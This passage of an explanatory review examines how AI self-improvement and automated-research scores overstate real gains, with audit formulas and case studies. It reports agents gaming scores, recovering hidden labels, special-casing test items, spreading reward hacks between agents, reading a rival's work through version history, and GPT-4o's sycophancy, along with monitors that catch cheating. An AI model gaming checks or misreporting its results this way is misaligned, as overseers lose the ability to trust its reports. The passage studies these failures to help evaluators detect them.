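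Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, because they made the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. That is plausible, but one trial of one method is weak evidence either way. They also conclude, more broadly, that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents found them on.

### Why limits and unfamiliar test data did not stop the shortcuts

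The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Some exploited patterns in the data that happened to predict the right answer, and some tried many random starting points and kept the ones that scored best. Others used the scoring program's output to recover hidden labels, or found the answers to coding questions without using either the weak model or the strong one. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they closed one, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the affected entries.

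Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent can ask for a score worked only when the limit was extreme, such as about 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit that left room for normal research, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same shortcuts reappeared. A limit on submissions does not change how much an agent can learn from each score, and an agent that has spotted a pattern in the data probably needs only one or two scores to confirm it.

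Test data from a different source did not help much either. Each task had a second test set from such a source, for example competition problems for maths, which should expose methods that work only on familiar questions. But on maths and code, the second set contained the same patterns that the agents had exploited, so the shortcuts worked there too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once, then testing their ideas on entirely new ones.

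### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study followed much of that advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into harmful help). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and training with each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes.

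The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 60% on each. The first method has a higher ordinary average, 63% to 60%, but its geometric mean is only 43%, compared with 60% for the second. A method that fails to improve on any one benchmark gets a geometric mean of zero.

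The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored each trained model and rejected any that did significantly worse on general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. Nobody could change the paper once the results were in. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

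For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The researchers used that hidden benchmark to choose one leading method per failure. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the audits by Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test while another rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Since nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, it was a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark.

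The audits also suggest that much of the optimisation was unnecessary. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different leaderboard ranks.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score (lower is better) | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
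| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model obeys them.) Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all of the improvement. This resembles the flat top of the best-of-n curve, although four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

### How far to trust the follow-up

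Anthropic's summary of the study compares the 85% of the deception gap that agents closed with the 20% that human researchers closed. The 85% is an average over the best methods from several agent runs, while the 20% is an average over all the proposals from six people. Claude's best method did about 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also had at most eight hours for each idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

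The check on general abilities was also too weak to detect moderate harm. It tested instruction following with only 200 prompts, so a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

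In the most ambitious trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a much better production result than the 0.5 points in April, but the agent was optimising the Petri audit score itself, so the 65% is again a result on a development set.

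After the runs, a second monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, which still tended to reveal their intentions. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

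### Memorising answers or finding a method

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) compared agents on the same production task, from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-filled transcript of someone reciting, a program must identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or report that the recording is not a recitation. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

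Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made three attempts from the same blank file. In the first study, the agents optimised their programs on the same recordings used to score them, and the program that reported mistakes also printed the right answers. Both agents found much the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex continued for up to 30 and wrote special cases for individual recordings, which its instructions did not prohibit. These special cases put between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each final program.

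For the second study, the researchers kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a final test and told both agents so. They also removed the right answers from the error reports and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files.

| Average of three runs (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, recordings the agents optimised | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, recordings the agents optimised | 0.069 | 0.020 |
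| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, leaving out non-recitations | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The stored answers disappeared. Codex still optimised harder, and its solutions to the main task now transferred better than Claude's, which the researchers had not expected. Codex lost on the full score only because one of its programs misclassified a non-recitation as a recitation. The test set contained only two non-recitations, so this mistake added 0.5 to that run's error. An agent that memorises answers when it can may therefore be the better choice once memorising is useless. The study used three runs per agent and made four changes at once, so it cannot show which change mattered or whether the difference between the agents would persist on other tasks.

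Six more runs with two other tools brought the total under the new rules to twelve, and none of them stored answers either. The winning program, by Codex, scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, while the hand-built production system scored 0.760. The Codex program now runs in the app.

This tenfold advantage depends largely on one of the two non-recitations, which the production system misjudged, adding 0.5 to its score of 0.760. Without that 0.5, the production system scores 0.26 against 0.079, or about three to one. The researchers also used the held-out results to choose the winner, which slightly inflates its advantage. But the production system had an advantage too, because developers had tuned it on about 20 of the same recordings. A threefold reduction in errors from an hour's unattended work is still a large gain.

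### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. One group of agents worked on a retrieval system, which places books on a kind of map so that books bought by the same people lie close together. The system's score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books.

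Engineers had spent four weeks reaching 3.79%. The agents' best version reached 6.90%, which gives the study's headline improvement of 1.82 times. The researchers then scored that version on 11 dates. The best score was 6.90%, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' result. With a spread of 0.28 points between dates, the best of 11 would typically be about 6.6% by chance, so 6.90% was high even for a best score. The gain held on every date, so it is real on this measure, but 1.63 times is the better estimate of its size.

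On another system, an agent grouped books into nested clusters and was scored mainly on how similar the books in each cluster were. The score rose from 0.348 to 0.735. But smaller clusters are automatically more uniform, and a cluster of one book is perfectly uniform. The agent raised the score by allowing many more clusters, until the deeper levels were mostly single books and useless for browsing. The researchers added a limit and further measures. In 15 runs, no version met the targets for similarity, consistent genres and cluster size together.

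Neither system let its agents alter the scoring program. This prevented tampering but did not help when the score rewarded the wrong thing. Chandran and colleagues report that the agent never questioned its measure, which they regard as an unsolved problem. The agents also had trouble remembering failures. One retested a training length at least six times, although its instructions stated that the setting did not work.

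An agent can also produce a benefit that its score does not measure. During an unrelated experiment, the agent on the retrieval system noticed that about 83% of books had no place on the map because nobody had bought them together with another book. It built a fallback based on the books' descriptions, which made 5.8 times as many books available to recommend but did not raise the score. Neither system's score had yet been compared with what customers do, though trials with customers were under way.

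### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent can build on another's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In some conditions, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work.

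| What the agent could see (one OpenAI model) | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

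The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Other agents can still learn a method that passes the tests from a rejected cheat. Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid did not test it.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. A message from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the record did not yet mark the cheat as accepted, but 82% of agents cheated despite the same message when it did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% versus 32%). That difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% versus 32%).

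These rates do not apply to every model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could not pass these problems, which is much harsher than normal work. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

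Sharing seems to help agents, so a team cannot simply stop it. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum in their work on sycophancy, the proportion of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The support company could do the same by posting a new version to its agents' forum only after it passes a test on the protected requests.

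### Settings that separated real gains from false ones

The number of benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues tested directly, made the clearest difference. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. They then gave three teams of eight agents a different jailbreak benchmark each. All three teams improved their own score, but their winning methods' average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

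Limiting refusals mattered almost as much, because the easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. The best version that passed this check scored 21.6. Without the check, the study would have reported a score of 48.0, from a version that failed it.

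However, agents also optimise against such a limit. The winning version only just met it, as did the winner of a similar run on a larger model. The check rejected a version only when the evidence of harm was clear, so slightly worse versions could pass if their measurements were lucky or imprecise. A team that uses a limit like this should measure the winner again with more data before relying on it.

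An agent's access also affects what it optimises. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted mainly when they had the test examples and were told to maximise the score. In the Quran study, one Codex run read a rival's unfinished solution through shared version history, and Claude runs twice left notes for future runs in their permanent memory. Nobody had asked for or forbidden either action. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs and gave every later run a fresh copy of the project with no history, earlier logs or test data. For the support company, isolation would also mean keeping the judge's written explanations for the protected requests away from the agents, because those explanations reveal which wording the judge accepts. A method such as REUSE goes further and returns only the decision.

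The remaining choice is who decides whether a gain is real. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lets agents use one evaluator freely but counts a gain only if it carries over to another that they cannot use. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) go beyond a second score and have an outside process examine the details. Their agent was improving a model of how much land burns in wildfires. Its two best versions scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 worldwide, a difference well within the noise. The higher-scoring version had lost 0.086 on its score for boreal forests, where fires do occur, while the other had lost only 0.004. The outside process checked the results for each region and chose the lower-scoring version.

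The judge in that process used the same language model as the agent, so the better decision probably came from the regional results and from judging after the agent had finished, not from a more capable judge. This is one clear case from one run, but the support company could easily copy the process. Before the company accepts an agent's winning version, someone outside the optimisation loop could compare its results for refunds, repairs and account problems separately, because a gain in the most common kind of request can hide a loss in the others.

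An outsider can check such a decision only if the agents' records are available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, an outsider can rerun the selected version but can't tell how many others it was compared with.

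## Checking a claimed gain with an independent measurement

A customer, manager or regulator who has to judge a reported gain usually had no part in producing it. Suppose, in the invented example, that a bank is considering the support assistant, and the company says the score has risen from 64% to 76%. The bank can't repeat months of trials, but it can ask for an *audit*, a measurement of the gain that doesn't rely on the choices or the grader behind the reported score.

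The team must not use the audit's tasks to make any choice, even a small one such as which of several finished versions to report. The audit's grader must not make the same systematic mistakes as the grader that guided the work. An audit can easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other.

The support company's pass rate of 76% on 10,000 recent answers meets the first condition, but it comes from the same judge, so it still includes all 12 points of the false gain. A panel of experts grading the 400 stored requests would not be misled by the confident wording, but they would still credit the assistant with any gain that came from special rules for individual stored requests.

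### How much false gain an audit lets through

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the paper in which Chen and colleagues described the loop that improves nothing, also covers audits whose grader shares part of the first judge's bias. Write *b* for the judge's bias on a given version of the system. The audit's error on that version is then

audit error = λ × *b* + other error

where the other error averages zero. If the audit's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's, λ is 0. If the audit uses the same judge in the same way, λ is 1. Subtracting the starting version from the final one gives

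expected audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in *b*)

In the support example the true gain is zero, and the judge's bias rose from 4 points to 16, a rise of 12.

| Audit grader (invented example) | Audit at the start | Audit months later | Audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares none of the bias (λ = 0) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Shares half of it (λ = 0.5) | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| The same judge (λ = 1) | 64% | 76% | 12 points |

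The middle row is the dangerous one because the bank would see a second grader confirm half of the gain on new requests, and might well attribute the other half to the usual shrinkage on new data.

The formula also works backwards. If luck played no part, the claimed gain is the true gain plus the rise in *b*, so

true gain = (audited gain − λ × claimed gain) / (1 − λ)

If the claimed gain is 12 points and the audited gain is 6, the true gain is 6 points when λ is 0, 4 points when λ is 0.25 and zero when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.6, the assistant has got worse by 3 points. For λ below 1, the true gain is positive only if the audited gain divided by the claimed gain is greater than λ. As λ approaches 1, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and the bank can learn almost nothing about the true gain from the audit.

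Long optimisation makes the audit's overstatement worse. If every accepted change raises the judge's bias by at least δ and λ isn't negative, the audit overstates the gain by at least λ × δ for each change. Six changes that each add 2 points of bias would be enough to produce the support example.

Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ. Zhou's maths models learned to write wrong answers that judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted. Conversely, the same model may share less of the bias with a different prompt. λ can also be negative. If the first judge overrates long answers and the auditor underrates them, the audit will understate a real gain.

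Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the property itself or experts whose agreement has been measured. For the support assistant, that means experts with access to the payment records. But a company with enough of their verdicts to estimate λ precisely could use them to measure the gain directly, as in the earlier section on trusted labels. The formula is more useful for interpreting other people's audits. It is also a simplification, because a real second grader probably shares some of the first grader's mistakes completely and others not at all.

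Chen and colleagues give an example of how to report an independent check, using the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own graders along with everything else. When a panel that included one of those graders scored its mathematical proofs, the system beat a baseline built by people. Without that grader, the system scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

### What self-improvement papers report

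Chen and colleagues also examined how often researchers run adequate audits. The 90 self-improvement studies they checked for null controls are among 114 papers, posted up to 17 October 2026, that ran a working loop and evaluated the result.

Eighty-one of the 90 (90%) tested the system on something beyond its development tasks, but only 54 (60%) clearly used tasks that had played no part in any selection. Another 14 also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which saved version to report. Five held out only part of the data behind their main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop. Only 20 of the 90 (22%) both ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results.

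As with the null controls, these figures are based mostly on a language model's classifications. A person classified a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and disagreed with the model on 177 items. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, agreed with the person on 174 of them.

The model's most important error here was to overstate how many papers had tests on unused tasks. It put the share at 66% of the sampled papers, but the corrected share was 41%. Among the 22 sampled papers whose researchers called their own system self-improving, the corrected results were that 45% had tests on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and had the model reclassify the other papers, but nobody checked the individual answers for most of those, so the 60% is probably too high. It is hard to tell by how much, because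 45% in a sample of 22 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 27% to 65%.

Independent graders are scarcest for open-ended work, where people need them most. Most of the 65 papers on problems with checkable answers relied on running the output or comparing it with known answers. The other 25 papers involved open-ended work, like the support assistant's, and only one of them had human raters alone grade the audit. Fifteen used a mixture of graders, four used only a model and five had no audit. In 14 of the 90 papers, the system also changed its own grader or tests. Eight of those 14 gave no fixed reference for comparing the old scores with the new, so a rising score may reflect only an easier test.

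Of the 114 papers Chen and colleagues examined, only 10 reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which is the easiest way for a reader to see the two diverge. In 24 of the 114, researchers reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 development tasks that guided it. On two held-out benchmarks it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is still a real improvement, about a quarter to a third of the gain on the development tasks.

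One robotics project accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot did not complete its target task once in 123 rounds. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object drew a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Trials in new scenes could not expose this habit because the same program judged them.

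### A better system or a better way of making one

Whether an audit needs repeated runs depends on the claim. If the bank wants only the assistant, it needs to know whether this version is better than the old one, however the company arrived at it. If it wants to buy the improvement process and run it on its own systems, one success is weak evidence, because the process may have succeeded by chance. In 66 of the 90 papers (73%), the researchers reported a single run or did not say how many they did.

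Some developers go further and claim that their system has become better at improving itself. A rising score can't establish this, because the starting point changes along with the process. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems, A and B, that both score zero, where any improvement process would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If a team ran an old process on A and a new one on B, the new one would look far better although the two were equally good.

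To check whether an updated improvement process is better than the original, a team can start both from the same system, give them the same budget and audit what each produces. Of the 26 papers claiming a better improvement process, only four did this. In one of them, MetaRSI, the original process added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Another project, AIDE², compared an agent it had discovered with one that people had designed. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers reported the result as inconclusive.

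Budgets matter for ordinary gains too. If the support company spent $50,000 on computing for its loop, the bank should ask what the company would have achieved by spending the same money on trying many versions of the original assistant. Only 33 of the 90 papers (37%) compared their loop with an alternative that had the same budget.

### Kentucky's two reading tests

Education researchers audited optimised scores long before AI developers did. In the early 1990s, Kentucky used a new state test, KIRIS, to hold schools to account. Some of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools had little reason to prepare for because it doesn't report scores for individual schools. NAEP had different questions and scorers, so it was independent in both the ways an audit needs.

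From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in one state rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on the national one (Education Week, 2008). The testing researcher Daniel Koretz had studied the state's results for the research institute RAND in *The validity of gains in scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998). He told Education Week that scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together, and that "the gains in the state test were bogus".

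Researchers call this *score inflation*, a rise in test results that exceeds the rise in what pupils have learned. But a gap between two tests can have other causes. In Texas, where scores on the state test also rose faster than scores on the national one, Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a generic one. The support company could make a similar argument if an auditor tested its assistant on another company's requests.

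The objection is a good reason not to treat the whole gap as false progress. It is less convincing for Kentucky's reading scores, because a large improvement in reading should have raised the national score at least a little, even if the national test matched the curriculum poorly.

Kentucky's results on the national test later improved, but the reliability of this independent check was then disputed. Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* describes the dispute, which was about pupils whom schools had excluded from the test. Excluding weak readers would raise the average without improving anyone's reading. A review found that the excluded pupils had done well enough on the state test that their absence made little difference, and the federal statistics agency declared the national gains genuine.

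That check relied on the state test, which Kentucky dropped after 1998 because of its flaws. According to Koretz's research, most of the excluded pupils had the state test read aloud to them, so their scores partly measured listening. The agency may have been right about the averages, but it checked the more trustworthy test against the less trustworthy one.

### What developers believed about AI

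People's estimates of how much a tool helps them are also a score, and companies often quote them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked such estimates in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

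The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics specialists asked to predict the result expected a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists expected 38%.

The developers had to define each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise when AI writes longer code or people divide their work into smaller pieces. Defining the tasks in advance prevents that. The time measurements were less independent, because developers reported their own hours. But a developer who thinks AI saves time seems more likely to under-report the hours spent with it than to exaggerate them, so misreporting would probably have hidden part of the slowdown.

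Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later tools, and the tools have since changed a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

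METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks were mostly those where developers expected AI to help most, so the measured savings are likely to be too low. The coin flip could not correct for this, because developers had held the tasks back beforehand.

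### Where the question stands

Methods that take less work give larger estimates. METR (2026) had an AI judge read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. The researcher who ran the analysis treats these figures as rough upper limits and thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

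In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median answers were that AI made people 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs it makes easy, such as building a dashboard for their data, which they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

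Another estimate uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. The size of the gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa says nobody knows this, so he tests a range of assumptions. He also accepts the volume of code as a measure of output, which Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid.

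METR also tried to measure the pace of progress at a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data that few outsiders have seen. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment took 11 weeks and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

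Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. Readers therefore know where evidence was removed, but have to rely on METR's judgement of what it showed.

The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of withheld tasks by asking everyone to speed up the same model-training script. People working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot study of a single task, and because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much either one helps compared with working alone.

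AI very probably speeds up experienced developers by now, and the slowdown of early 2025 occurred with tools they have since replaced. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the gain, and it is getting harder to compare directly with unaided work because fewer people agree to work without AI. The gap of about 40 points between what developers believed and what they recorded still stands, but as of May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had measured both for the same people. The gap is a good reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains, but it can't be subtracted from them as a correction.

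### Judging the evidence separately from the claim

A claim can be right even when the evidence for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic based part of its argument on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

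METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Someone judging the support company's gain should likewise be ready to find the company's evidence inadequate but accept the gain on other evidence, since a badly measured improvement may still be real.

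The bank could begin with these questions.

| Question | Error it detects | Answer for the support assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any choice depend on the test tasks? | Overfitting to the tasks | Yes for the 400 stored requests, no for the 10,000 recent ones |
| How many versions did the team score, and how did it pick this one? | A lucky winner | Many, by highest score, though luck can't explain 76% on 10,000 answers |
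| How often is the audit's grader wrong about answers written *after* the optimisation? | Bias shared with the first judge | It is the same judge, and it now passes 55% of bad answers |
| What can the grader not see? | Parts of the objective missing from the score | Payment records and later messages from the customer |
| Did the grader or the mix of tasks change between the two measurements? | A change in the yardstick | No, only the answers changed |
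| Which cases are missing, and who left them out? | Gains from dropping hard cases | None of the 400, but nobody recorded how staff chose them |
| Does the whole process produce a gain when someone runs it again? | One lucky run | The team ran it once |
| What would the same budget have achieved another way? | A gain from extra spending alone | The team never compared |

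## Responding when the score and the check disagree

In the invented support example, the judge passes 76% of the assistant's answers and the experts accept 60%. The company can stop optimising, go back to an older version, or recalibrate, repair or replace the judge. The right choice depends on why the two figures differ.

### Finding out which measurement is wrong

The earlier checks rule out chance and overfitting to the stored requests, so the remaining explanation is that either the judge or the experts graded wrongly. Of the 200 answers that both graded, the judge passed 44 that the experts rejected and failed 12 that they accepted. Someone should check these 56 cases, and a random sample of the cases where the judge and experts agreed, against the payment records and the customers' later messages. If the records confirm the experts' verdicts, the judge was wrong about the 56 cases.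 If they instead show dozens of refunds that the experts missed, the company would need to correct the experts' instructions and leave the assistant alone.

Sometimes the score and the check are both right. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers a dispute that began the day after Google launched Gemini 4 with impressive scores. A report suggested that the model struggled in real-world use, and Google defended its performance. Good benchmark results and users' complaints can both be accurate if users bring tasks that the benchmarks leave out. The developer then has to decide which tasks matter, and better calibration won't help with that decision.

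### What each response costs

Stopping the optimisation keeps the problem from growing, since every further change chosen by the judge may add false passes. Stopping also does little harm, because the team can start again the next day and loses only a week or two of progress if the alarm was false.

A rollback protects customers from the suspect version, but it discards any real improvements along with the false ones. The old version may also resolve no more requests than the new one. The support assistant resolved 60% of requests both before and after the changes. The team would roll it back because the new version answers unresolved requests more confidently, so customers may wait for refunds that nobody has issued. A team can roll back only if the old version still runs, which it won't if a supplier has withdrawn the underlying model.

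The company may not be able to tell which changes were harmful and undo only those. Suppose six changes each raised the false-pass rate by 5 points, together taking it from 25% to 55%. Measuring one of those rises to within 5 points would take about 1,800 expert labels for each version. Rolling back all the changes and then retesting the most promising ones would cost much less.

Recalibration corrects the reported figure without changing the assistant or the judge. With 200 fresh labels, the company can replace 76% with 60% within days. This is enough if it only needs an accurate figure for a customer. But if it keeps choosing versions by the judge's score, the new calibration will go out of date as the old one did.

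The judge has also become less sensitive to real progress. Fixing 8 unresolved requests added about 5 passes at the start, but it adds only about 3 now that the judge passes 55% of unresolved answers. A wording change that raises the false-pass rate by 5 points still adds 8 passes. Recalibration can't restore that sensitivity, so a team that wants to keep optimising has to repair or replace the judge.

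Repairing the judge breaks the comparison with older scores, because a stricter judge will give the same assistant a lower score. The company therefore has to save the assistant's old answers and regrade them with the new judge. It also needs to check whether the repair worked, using labels that it didn't use to make the repair.

Retiring a score makes sense when repairing it would take more work than building a new one, or when it no longer separates good versions from bad ones. But the team loses its record of past progress and may have nothing better to use. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a replacement, but had to withdraw that recommendation five months later.

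### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced such a decision before updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Tests on stored data generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, as they do before every launch, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related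 problems.

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

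The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new training reward used. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well both in training and in the test. In the audit formula, λ was probably close to 1 for this error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The staff's impressions were more independent of the reward but vague, and OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them.

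Testing each change separately had not revealed the problem, because each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

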